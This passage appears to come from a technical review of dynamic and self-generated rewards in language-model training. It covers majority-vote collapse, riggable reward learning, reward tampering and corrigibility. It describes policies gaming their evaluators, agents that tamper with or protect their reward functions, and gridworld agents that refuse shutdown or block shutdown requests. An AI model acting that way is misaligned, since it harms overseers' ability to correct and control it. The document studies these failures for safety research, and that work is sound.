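Refitting therefore adds b·d·log k. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from one to two helps as much as going from four to eight. Refitting does not remove the loss from random errors, which is part of a. The prediction assumes that a and b are the same in every round and that the distances add up.

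Wolf and colleagues later ran an experiment that could test this, using a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 and 160 million. The gains faded after three rounds, which fits a logarithm, although four rounds are too few to establish the shape of the curve. Each refit narrowed the gap between the learned reward and the gold model, but in every round the two diverged again once the policy had moved far enough from the answers in the latest data.

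Reward models trained on comparisons from all rounds did better than those trained on only the newest round or on a fixed-size sample. Part of the benefit must come from having more data. Old comparisons may also stop a policy from returning to mistakes that its recent answers no longer contain. Averaging the reward models from different rounds took less compute, but with the smaller models it was no better than using the latest reward model.

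The policy that Wolf and colleagues carried forward over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Its answers had lost variety, which left later training with few alternatives to reinforce. When the researchers started from a blend of earlier parameters instead, the policies improved steadily on average, but the most damaged runs still did not recover.

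This seems to count against the 2022 prediction, which assumes that each round continues from the last. Round length probably explains the difference. In the prediction, more rounds means shorter ones, so each can end before it does much damage. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps per round, long enough for the policy to exploit the reward. Developers who carry a policy forward need to refit the reward early. If they refit late, they should go back to a clean copy of the policy, although this loses whatever else it had learned.

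Some systems also update the reference model. In repeated rounds of DPO, the previous policy usually becomes the new reference, so the penalty for moving away from the reference restarts from zero each round. A policy can then drift far over many rounds even if the penalty in each round is small. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes how, if noisy labels bias one round's policy, the bias also becomes part of the next round's training objective and can grow.

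*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that takes early refitting to an extreme, updating the reward model and a nine-billion-parameter policy after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a policy trained against a frozen reward model that had used 200,000. Besides updating often, the system estimates how uncertain the reward model is and uses this to choose which answers to compare.

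Ordinary refitting uses only the answers the policy happens to write, so an error in how the reward scores rare answers remains until such answers come up in training. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) cites a result that, without deliberate exploration, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens.

Asghari and colleagues found that earlier methods using frequent refitting improved for a while and then collapsed. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

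Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue more pessimistically, in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that rewards and policies that adapt to each other often settle into shared blind spots, and that the policy learns to game its evaluator. The refitting experiments don't support this as a general rule, since outside labels did shrink the error. The worry is more plausible where the policy helps to produce the labels, or where it is capable enough to mislead the evaluator deliberately. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do that, and cautioned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones.

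Human raters can also be wrong in consistent ways. None of the gold-model experiments could detect this kind of error because they treated the gold model as the truth, and Asghari and colleagues used the same simulated rater to supply labels and grade the results. In an early experiment with human feedback, a robot hand learned to position itself between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. New labels from people watching through the same camera would have rewarded the trick again.

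## What happens when a model's confidence or agreement with itself is the reward?

Some training methods compute the reward from the model's own outputs, without human labels or a separate judge. This intrinsic reward assumes that an answer is more likely to be right if the model is confident in it or keeps arriving at it. Every change to the model changes the scores it gets next, and nothing external corrects them.

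When a model's answers agree with each other, they are often correct. On mathematics problems, for example, the most common answer from many attempts tends to be right more often than a single attempt. But rewarding the model for matching that answer also changes the attempts that determine the next most common answer.

### Confidence and majority vote

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, sort intrinsic rewards into two families. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as whether a final answer matches an answer key.) One family rewards confidence. A typical version averages the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to each token it wrote:

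reward = (1/T) · Σ log π(token t | the question and earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer and π is the probability the policy gives each one. An answer scores −0.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9, and −0.69 if every token had a probability of 0.5.

The other family rewards agreement. The policy attempts a question N times, and each attempt is scored by a vote:

reward = 1 if the final answer matches the most common of the N answers, and 0 otherwise

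When a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself, the most common of its sampled answers earns the reward, even with less than half of the votes. Voting needs short answers that a program can compare, so it suits mathematics but not essays. Confidence can be computed for any text, but it is useful as a reward only if it correlates with correctness, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that optimisation can weaken that correlation.

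### Working the loop by hand

As before, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β scales each answer's probability by e^(reward/β). A vote gives the majority answer a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. If p is the probability of the majority answer, one full round of training therefore multiplies its odds by e^(1/β):

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

Suppose β is 1, so the multiplier is about 2.72. On some question, the model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.60, the right answer with probability 0.30 and other answers the rest of the time. Applying the multiplier three times raises the odds of the wrong answer from 1.5 to 4.1, then 11.1, then 30.1.

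| Round | Wrong majority answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The probability of the right answer falls as fast as that of the nonsense answers because the vote gives them all the same reward, zero. If the majority answer had been right, the same training would have raised the model's accuracy on this question from 60% to 97%.

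A test score averages over questions where the model's favourite answer is right and questions where it is wrong, so it can hide losses on the second group. For example, a model might give its favourite answer with a probability of 0.60 on each of 100 questions. That answer is right on 70 of them, and on the other 30 the right answer has a probability of 0.30. Average accuracy starts at 51% and reaches 68% after three rounds of training, although the model has almost stopped giving the right answer to those 30 questions. If the favourite answer to each question stays the same, accuracy can never pass 70%, which the model could have reached without training by taking a majority vote over many sampled answers.

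Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but He et al. proved that the majority answer's probability still converges to 1 as long as the same answer keeps winning the vote and every update makes it more probable. They call this sharpening and extend the analysis to confidence rewards. *PowerFlow* (2026) also proves that repeated majority-vote updates with a KL penalty converge to a single answer.

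Taking more votes does not solve the problem, because a larger vote more reliably picks the model's most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds how often the vote is right on questions with two possible answers. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time, a vote among 64 attempts picks it at most 28% of the time, and a vote among 256 attempts picks it at most 0.6% of the time.

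### Early gains, then collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues tested Self-Rewarded Training, a method that uses majority voting to set rewards. At each step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 mathematics problems. Answers that matched the majority earned a reward of 1, and a standard reinforcement-learning update followed. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, and tested it on competition problems outside its training data.

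At first, the self-trained model improved about as fast as one trained on the true answers. On two of the three training sets, it essentially matched that model's peak accuracy. On the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, its accuracy roughly doubled over the first 400 to 600 steps or so and then fell sharply, while the model trained on true answers kept improving slowly. The self-trained model's peak on DAPO was about 75% of the other model's final accuracy.

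As accuracy fell, the self-assigned reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. The collapsed model responded to almost every question with a string of near-random tokens followed by the same final answer. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this policy is optimal for their reward, since a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself.

The sharpening theorem does not predict this outcome. Under the theorem, each question settles on the answer that was most common at the start, and one template answer cannot have been the most common on thousands of different problems. The collapse must have overturned many of the original majorities, which violates the theorem's first assumption. The worked example therefore describes how a model becomes surer of its existing answers, but it leaves out a second danger. Because all questions share the same parameters,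 training can find a shortcut that wins the vote on every question.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five intrinsic rewards, using a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, but the failures differed. The fall was gradual with majority voting and one confidence measure. Multiplying token probabilities favoured very short answers, because every extra token lowers the product. Two rewards that averaged confidence over tokens encouraged repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

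The researchers varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of attempts. Nearly all settings eventually failed, and a run that combined the most stable ones still collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

### What determines when collapse comes

Batch size and the number of attempts affected when collapse occurred, but He and colleagues attribute the timing mostly to the starting model, particularly how well its confidence tracks correctness. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the seven models they tested lasted between 14 and 195 steps before fewer than 1% of their rewards were accurate. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training on true answers, so briefly training candidate models until they collapse can help developers choose a base model.

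The size of the training set also affects whether the model collapses. Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse, while training on 512 or more did. The researchers suspect that a model can fit a few problems one by one without changing its general behaviour. Shafayat and colleagues offer a related explanation. On a small set, the model's attempts at each question soon agree, so they all get the same reward and learning stops. On a large set, new disagreements keep arising and push the model towards a shortcut.

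This makes intrinsic rewards better suited to test-time training, in which a model trains on the questions it is about to answer, without seeing the answers. When He and colleagues did this with 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and then held steady.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to avoid collapse on DAPO. The first was to stop training near peak accuracy, which they could detect by checking 1% of the problems with known answers, so this method still used a little external feedback. The second was to train on only the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse. The third was to take all the majority votes from the starting model and keep them fixed. This was much more stable than updating the votes and performed about as well, so in this case the dynamic reward added a risk without a clear benefit.

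### When wrong votes cancel out

Sharpening alone cannot explain all the gains from voting. He et al. trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial answer, right or wrong. But training on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong still improved the model on other problems.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how this can happen. A training step adds up the changes suggested by a whole batch of questions, and less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a question comes from that question's own contribution. The effect of wrong votes depends on whether they push the parameters in the same direction. If 100 wrong votes all push the same way, their combined change is 100 times as large as one vote's, but if they push in unrelated directions, they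 largely cancel and the combined change is only about ten times as large.

The researchers compared updates from majority votes with updates from true answers in five models. After they corrected for sampling noise, the two pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error. They then flipped 30% of the true labels at random, which shortened the expected update but didn't change its direction. When they instead flipped 31% by a shared rule that penalised long correct answers and rewarded short wrong ones, the expected update lay at about 97 degrees to the correct one, so it no longer moved the model the right way.

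Before a short training run by Wilson and colleagues, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 difficult test problems. After 20 steps of training on majority votes for other problems, it was right on 13 of them. Training on true answers still did better, raising majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for training on votes.

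Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They trained three models on the test questions themselves and followed each question separately. The models could already solve 44.5% of the questions reliably. Training taught them to solve another 0.7% and made them worse at 21.6%. Most of the damage was in the weakest model, a three-billion-parameter Llama. It got worse at 54% of the MATH-500 problems even as its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. On the problems it ended up failing, the right answer had at first won more than half of the votes, but by the last third of training it almost never won. A stronger Qwen model got worse at only 0.8% of the problems.

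The two sets of results are compatible. Wilson and colleagues trained for only 20 steps, with new questions at each step, and they predict that errors will build up when training repeats questions, as it did in Lin and colleagues' experiments. Small datasets may therefore prevent a general collapse while still locking in wrong answers to particular questions, which an average score can hide.

### The self-confirming loop

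Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, developed three measures of what goes wrong with these rewards.

*Noise* is the average gap between the reward an answer gets and the reward it should get. In the worked example, the wrong answer gets 1 instead of 0 and the right answer gets 0 instead of 1, so the noise is 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90. After three rounds, it rises to 0.99.

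*Self-feedback* measures how closely the reward matches the one the policy would have given itself. It is 1 minus the average gap between the two, so it equals 1 when a single policy supplies its own votes.

*Skew* measures whether the errors mostly give wrong answers too much credit (over-reward) or right answers too little (under-reward). It is the ratio of under-reward to over-reward, minus the ratio that unbiased errors would produce. For a model that is right half the time, unbiased errors would produce equal amounts of both. A negative skew means that over-reward makes up a larger share of the errors than it would if they were unbiased.

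Tan and colleagues separated the three effects by corrupting correct rewards for arithmetic problems in controlled ways. More noise slowed learning and eventually caused collapse. At the same level of noise, over-reward did more damage than under-reward. Strong self-feedback helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. Ordinary intrinsic rewards had strong self-feedback, and they became noisier and drifted towards over-reward during training.

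Their remedy, called RLER (reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards), uses two policies that train on different questions and pool their votes. Suppose one policy gives the wrong answer with probability 0.60 and the right one with 0.30, while the other gives them with 0.10 and 0.70. The pooled shares are 0.35 and 0.50, so the right answer wins. Each answer's reward is then

reward = (1 − α) · (its share of the pooled votes) + α · (1 if it won, 0 if not)

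where α is higher when the policies are more confident in the winner. With a doubtful winner, other answers keep some credit. The method also trains on fewer of the winning answers when confidence is low, and at the end it merges the two policies into one.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy | At least one of eight attempts right |
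|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Model judges its own answers | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Best earlier intrinsic method | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

RLER performed almost as well as training on true answers, but the model's chance of getting at least one right answer in eight attempts fell slightly below its starting level. RLER therefore reduced the loss of right answers that were in the minority but did not eliminate it.

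In *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), separate models reward each other. In the paper's simplified analysis of training, a single model converges to the right answer only if its starting probability of giving that answer is above 0.5. Two models that supervise each other both converge to it if their starting probabilities add up to more than 1. A model that starts at 0.2 can therefore reach the right answer with a partner at 0.9, but with a partner at 0.7, both converge to the wrong one. In experiments, pairs from different model families worked better because they shared fewer mistakes. By the end of training, two such models were each about 22 percentage points more accurate on MATH-500 than with majority voting alone.

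Another approach is to reward variety. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses a force that pulls the policy towards giving every answer equal probability. With ten possible answers and a reward for agreement, only policies with one dominant answer are stable if the force is below 0.10, and only an even spread is stable above about 0.28. Between those values, the outcome depends on the starting policy. A force that treats all answers alike can keep the right answer available, but it cannot make it more probable than a wrong one. In a test on MATH-500, a bonus for rare answers preserved more right answers among the attempts but lowered the accuracy of single attempts.

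Several models can still share a mistake, as Zhou's panel of judges did. Chu and colleagues' J-Zero reduced its reliance on self-agreement in another way, by ranking answers according to how they were produced.

### A proof that self-rewarding works

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, appear to contradict these warnings. They prove that repeated self-rewarding becomes more reliable with more data, and they argue that it overcomes a poor starting model. Their reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its whole response. After T rounds with n samples each, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem gives

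P(the top response has probability 1 − δ or less) ≲ 1/(γδ√n) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model still gives its top response a probability below a threshold set by δ. κ₀ measures how uncertain the starting model was, as the average of 1 divided by the probability of its top response. If that probability is always 1%, κ₀ is 100. The last term, which contains κ₀, shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

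The proof assumes that training can reach the ideal policy for each update, and that a regularisation setting is small enough. It also assumes that the model's minimum confidence, c, is above zero, where c is the lowest probability the model gives its top response on any prompt in any round. Finally, the top response's log-probability must always exceed the runner-up's by at least γ, which must also be above zero.

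These assumptions limit how far the model can recover from a poor start. Because c covers the starting model as well as the later ones, 1/√c can never be smaller than √κ₀, so a starting model with low confidence weakens the bound however many rounds follow. This matters a lot for long responses, since a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has an overall probability of about 0.00003.

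More importantly, the theorem covers confidence but not correctness. A model that gave the same template answer to every question with near certainty would satisfy its conclusion. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference". Their result therefore agrees with the sharpening theorem, although they present the same process as a success. The result also does not directly cover systems such as Yuan and colleagues', in which the model writes out a score against a rubric.

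### How a loop can entrench a tendency

The same arithmetic applies to questions with no right answer. Suppose a model recommends the cautious option in some dilemma 52% of the time. With β at 1, three rounds of majority voting would raise this to 96%. By Section 1's definition of a preference as a consistent choice, the loop would have turned a nearly even split into a preference. The model would not need to want this outcome, understand the vote or try to influence its training, because the update follows from counting answers.

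Khattar, Rashid and colleagues provide the best evidence of this outside mathematics in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained five small models by majority vote on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful requests. With one set of requests in the mixture, a Qwen model's compliance with those requests fell from 36% to 2%. With another set instead, its compliance rose from 82% to 94%. The model's accuracy on mathematics was also lower after this training, at 32% to 36%, compared with 37.7% after training on mathematics alone.

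How the votes are counted also affects which behaviour the model learns. A smaller Qwen model complied with 74% of the requests in the second set before training and none afterwards. Khattar and colleagues note that their method compared only the ends of answers. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful answers end in many different ways, so refusals could win the vote even when most answers complied.

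A reinforced tendency can also spread to other kinds of requests. When the researchers trained on ordinary instructions instead of harmful requests, three models became more likely to comply with harmful requests, presumably because training had reinforced following instructions in general.

None of this shows that the models acquired goals in the stronger sense of pursuing an outcome by different routes in different situations. The researchers tested the models on new requests of the same kind, where a strengthened habit would produce the same results. The collapsed model's template answer is also a habit, since it never changes with the situation. But a more consistent tendency is a step towards a goal, and nothing in a loop without an outside check favours the tendencies that developers intended.

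### What mathematics tests cannot show about values

Most evidence on intrinsic rewards comes from mathematics. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) extends it to programming. Researchers can check answers in both fields, so they can see when a model's reward rises but its accuracy doesn't. A model's reward would also rise if the model became more certain of a bad judgement about whom to trust or when to defer to a user, but researchers would have no answer key to reveal the mistake.

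Errors about values may also be less likely to cancel out than errors in algebra, which often come from slips specific to one problem. A tendency to flatter users could affect thousands of conversations in the same way, pushing training in one direction. Wilson and colleagues predict that self-generated labels will do worst where a misconception is widespread. But shared errors do not always ruin training. The same researchers also tested a ready-made reward model whose preferences recurred across mathematics problems, and its updates still pointed almost exactly in the right direction.

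Finally, good mathematics results are weak evidence of how the rest of a model's behaviour has changed. Khattar and colleagues found that training on mathematics alone barely changed how often most of their models complied with harmful requests. That is mildly reassuring, but the runs lasted only 250 steps and the largest model had eight billion parameters. One model's compliance on one set of requests fell from 35% to 5%, which no one could have detected from its mathematics score.

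## When does a model gain by steering what its reward becomes?

A majority vote can entrench a tendency even if the model has no foresight. A system that can predict how its actions will change its reward poses another danger, because it may score more by changing the reward than by doing the task. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when a system can gain this way. They studied an ideal agent that learns its reward function, the rule that turns outcomes into rewards, while acting to earn as much reward as possible.

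### The child who asks for career advice

Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The child's career earns a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". The numbers reflect how easy each reward is to earn, not how worthwhile each career is.

Whether the child can steer its own goal depends on what it believes the parents will answer.

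| What the child believes | Chance the mother answers "banker" | Chance the father does | Type of learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

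The definitions rest on an average over everything that could happen to the agent:

expected reward function = Σ P(history | policy) · (reward function learned from that history)

A history is a full record of the agent's actions and observations. The learning process is riggable if the agent can change this average by choosing a different policy. In the last row, asking the mother always produces the banker's reward function and asking the father always produces the doctor's, so the child learns nothing from either answer. It chooses its own goal when it chooses whom to ask, and it gains nine points by asking the mother.

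A process is unriggable if the average reward function stays the same whatever the agent does. With separate coin tosses, the child expects an even mixture of the two reward functions from either parent, so it has no reason to prefer one parent over the other.

An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. The right reward function depends only on facts about the world, and the agent's experience can only reveal those facts. If the parents are sure to agree, the child's career is already fixed, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. Separate coin tosses do not meet this condition, because when the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's career depends on which parent it asks and not only on facts about the world.

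An agent can choose what to investigate without rigging anything. An ideal learner's average belief after any test equals its belief before the test. But a reward model trained on comparisons is not an ideal learner, because it extrapolates from the answers it has seen. By writing different answers, a policy can shift the scores the next reward model gives on average. By this definition, most of the loops in earlier sections are riggable, including Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model and J-Zero.

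### Why unriggable is not enough

Armstrong and colleagues show with a chess example that an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent normally earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards, so that it earns the point when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the swap does not rig the process. But losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent gains by swapping the rewards and then losing.

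They also proved that every unriggable process leads to the same best behaviour as some uninfluenceable process, defined over a large enough set of possible worlds. That uninfluenceable process can involve strange rewards. For the child with separate coin tosses, if both parents would say "banker", the matching reward is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

The result also covers the chess agent. Although the agent loses on purpose, its behaviour is the best possible for some reward that depends only on the world. Making a reward uninfluenceable therefore removes the gain from steering it, but developers still have to choose the right reward.

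### Losing out under every goal

With a riggable process, an agent may knowingly choose an action that is worse under every goal it could end up with. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother loses the agent one point whichever career follows. Asking the mother then scores 9 under the banker's reward function and 0 under the doctor's, while asking the father scores 10 and 1. Asking the father is better by one point under both, but the agent may still ask the mother, because her answer gives it the banker's reward function and a score of 9, while the father's answer gives it the doctor's and a score of 1.

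But the parent the child asks also determines which reward function scores the result, so the child never compares the two parents under the same function. It gets 9 from the banker's function if it asks the mother and 1 from the doctor's function if it asks the father, so it asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty.

They proved that an agent never sacrifices reward with certainty if the process is unriggable and the agent maximises its expected reward. They also proved that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each candidate reward function with another and treats mixtures consistently, so an even mixture of two functions becomes an even mixture of their replacements.

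The proof constructs a case where the agent makes this sacrifice. If two actions lead to different expected reward functions, the proof can always choose replacement functions so that the first action leads to one that gives high rewards and the second to one that gives low rewards. It then makes the first action slightly worse than the second under both functions, as the fee does for asking the mother. The agent still takes the first action because the higher rewards more than make up for the loss.

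The theorem leaves open whether a particular riggable process causes a sacrifice with its actual rewards. That depends on whether some of the possible rewards are easier to earn than others. If both careers paid 10, for example, the child would avoid the fee and ask the father. With a strict judge and a lenient one, the lenient judge's reward is easier to earn.

### Three failures in a small grid

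Armstrong and colleagues then trained agents in a grid of twelve squares. Each agent could collect money, worth 10 under the banker reward function, or a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor reward function, and each move reduced its reward by 0.1. It could ask a parent by entering that parent's square, and if it asked neither, each reward function counted for half. The agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation. The researchers ran every setup 1,000 times.

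They compared the ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" agent, whose correct career was whatever the mother would say if asked. They treated her answer as the truth for both agents.

| What the parents will answer | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Its nominal reward | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
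| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate coin tosses | Ask the father, who is nearer, and obey | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent already knew what the mother would say. But the banker's reward counted in full only after she had said it, so the agent spent five moves visiting her and learned nothing. The counterfactual agent went straight to the money in one move.

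In the second case, the agent gained by not asking either parent. Without an answer, half of the banker's reward still counted, so taking the money gave it 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 points. Asking either parent would have left it with less than one point. The correct career was doctor, so the money was worth nothing and the agent's true reward was −0.1, the penalty for one move.

In the third case, the agent asked the father because the round trip to his square was two moves shorter. When the parents agreed, the agent earned 5.2 on average. When they disagreed, it pursued the wrong career and lost 0.3. Each happened half the time, so the overall average was 2.45.

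The 2.45 depends on the researchers' rule that the mother is right. If the father had been the authority, asking him would have been ideal. The refusal to ask is stronger evidence of a problem because both parents would have given the same answer. This case also looks most like a dynamic reward, because a policy that held back a type of answer until raters had stopped labelling would avoid the question in the same way.

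When the parents were sure to agree, the two agents behaved identically and earned 5.2.

### A reward the agent cannot reach

Armstrong and colleagues explain their remedy using an agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope. The agent cannot influence a reward that was written an hour ago, but if the reward will be written in an hour's time, the agent can write it itself. Their remedy is to use the reward that people would have written if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still forge a message, but it learns nothing from the forgery about what people would otherwise have written.

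This works for any learning process. Developers fix a default policy and define the reward by what the process would have produced if the agent had followed it:

P(reward function | world) = Σ P(history | default policy, world) · P(reward function | history)

In the grid, the default was to walk three squares east to the mother, so the counterfactual agent always treated her answer as correct.

A language-model version of counterfactual rewards would score answers as the judge would if a frozen, earlier policy had written all of the judge's training examples. This would keep the new policy from influencing the judge, and developers could build it fairly directly by running the frozen policy alongside the new one. But the judge would then learn nothing from the new policy's answers, which would be its most useful training examples. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, labels on new answers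 narrowed the gap between the learned reward and the true one.

Armstrong and colleagues accept a more general version of this drawback. They write that a learning process people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable". The agent's behaviour affects whether people step in and what they change, and therefore the resulting reward. To avoid this, developers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". The paper leaves open whether a process could be nearly unriggable and still easy to correct, which is roughly what developers of dynamic rewards need.

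### Judging the future by today's reward

Another approach leaves the reward open to change and alters how the agent plans. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) examines when an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward, meaning that it can tamper and would receive more reward if it did.

In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The developers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives a point for each rock and takes one away for each diamond. A certain person corrects the function if the agent passes them. The agent can also step on two tiles that change the function directly.

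An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent scores each future state with whatever reward function will be in force at that time. Its best plan is to set both values to +1 and collect everything. A current-reward agent instead scores all future states with the function it has now:

ordinary agent: maximise Σ R_later(state), with the function in force at each later step

current-reward agent: maximise Σ R_now(state), with today's function throughout

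Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation and credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber. It removes the motive to inflate later rewards, because the model scores future outcomes with its current reward function, and inflating a later function would not raise those scores.

The agent may still have a motive to protect its current reward function. If a correction would make it collect diamonds, its future work would score poorly under that function. An agent that takes this into account walks around the person, leaves the tiles alone and gathers rocks, so its reward is safe from tampering but remains wrong.

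Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that lacks this motive too, because it ignores how its goal will change. It plans as if it will always collect rocks, so it has no reason to seek or avoid correction. It takes the direct route past the person, who corrects it, and it then collects diamonds as the developers wanted.

Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and the intended score is diamonds minus rocks. The ordinary agent, which tampers with its reward, scores −1. The agent that protects its reward from correction scores −2, and the agent that ignores future changes to its reward scores +1. In this example, refusing correction does more harm than tampering.

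An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function won't protect it from accidents, and can't prepare for a correction it doesn't anticipate. An uninfluenceable learner could allow for several possible goals and avoid actions that would be hard to undo. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that an agent plans around what it might learn but doesn't resist if people change how it learns.

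These results also depend on assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people can see the reward function, the agent may gain by changing it to look cooperative. This assumption is doubtful for language models, because developers watch reward scores and use them to decide which model to release.

Everitt and colleagues use causal diagrams that can rule out a motive to tamper but can't establish that one exists. Their analysis also leaves out goal misgeneralisation.

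### Can a goal be both stable and correctable?

Developers want a good goal to survive pressure from users, accidents and further training, but they also want to be able to replace a bad one. An agent that judges every change by its present goal cannot tell these cases apart, because correcting a bad goal looks like damage to the goal.

Developers may need to correct a goal because it was misspecified, because it misgeneralised, or because they have changed their minds (Hudson, 2025, *Corrigibility Transformation*). Researchers call an agent corrigible if it has no incentive to avoid such corrections made through approved channels.

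Simple penalties and rewards do not achieve this. Hudson describes an agent that, on its way to a target, crosses a square where it may receive a shutdown request. Left alone, the agent refuses the request. If developers forbid refusal, it first detours to press a button that blocks requests. If they instead reward it for accepting requests, it goes back and forth over the square to trigger more of them.

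Hudson's solution starts by letting the agent refuse updates at no cost, so that it has no reason to prevent them in more elaborate ways. The agent then gets a new reward:

new reward = value of the action under the old goal if the agent refuses updates + a small bonus if it accepts them

Suppose the direct route is worth 10 points if the agent refuses to shut down, but only 5 if it accepts, because it may be shut down before it arrives. Taking the detour to the button subtracts one point.

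| Action | Value under the old goal | New reward, with a bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Go direct, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |
| Go direct, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |

The agent now prefers to go straight to the target and to accept a shutdown request on the way. The new reward arrives as soon as the agent chooses an action, and the agent does not plan for later rewards, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal. Hudson proved that no other corrigible goal does better when judged by the old goal.

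In Hudson's first gridworld experiment, agents trained with the new reward usually behaved as intended, and agents trained in standard ways almost never did. The second experiment tested whether agents would accept a new goal, and a large reward for accepting updates worked about as well as the new reward. Language models also made far fewer attempts to avoid shutdown when their prompts described a goal of this kind, but a prompt is a much weaker test than training on the new reward. For a complex task, developers would also have to estimate the values in the table with another learned model, which could be wrong.

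*‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) groups earlier proposals that make an agent indifferent to some feature of its situation, such as whether someone turns it off.

Some philosophers doubt that the conflict is as deep as these papers suggest. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the usual case for shutdown resistance leaves out important assumptions. Staying switched on helps with most goals taken one at a time, but an agent may have several, and one of them could be to respect people's wishes.

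Thorstad also examines a theorem by Elliott Thornley. Under its assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it interfered with the button. As a counterexample to this way of thinking, Thorstad describes a dog that would rather eat something disgusting off the street but drops it when asked.

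A goal like "do this unless asked to stop" can be both stable and correctable. An agent with that goal could still gain by keeping people from asking, so the goal also has to rule out interfering with the request. For a dynamic reward, this would mean training a model to value the correction process more than any particular version of the judge. It's far from clear that training can instil such a goal reliably.

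### Letting a model write its own score

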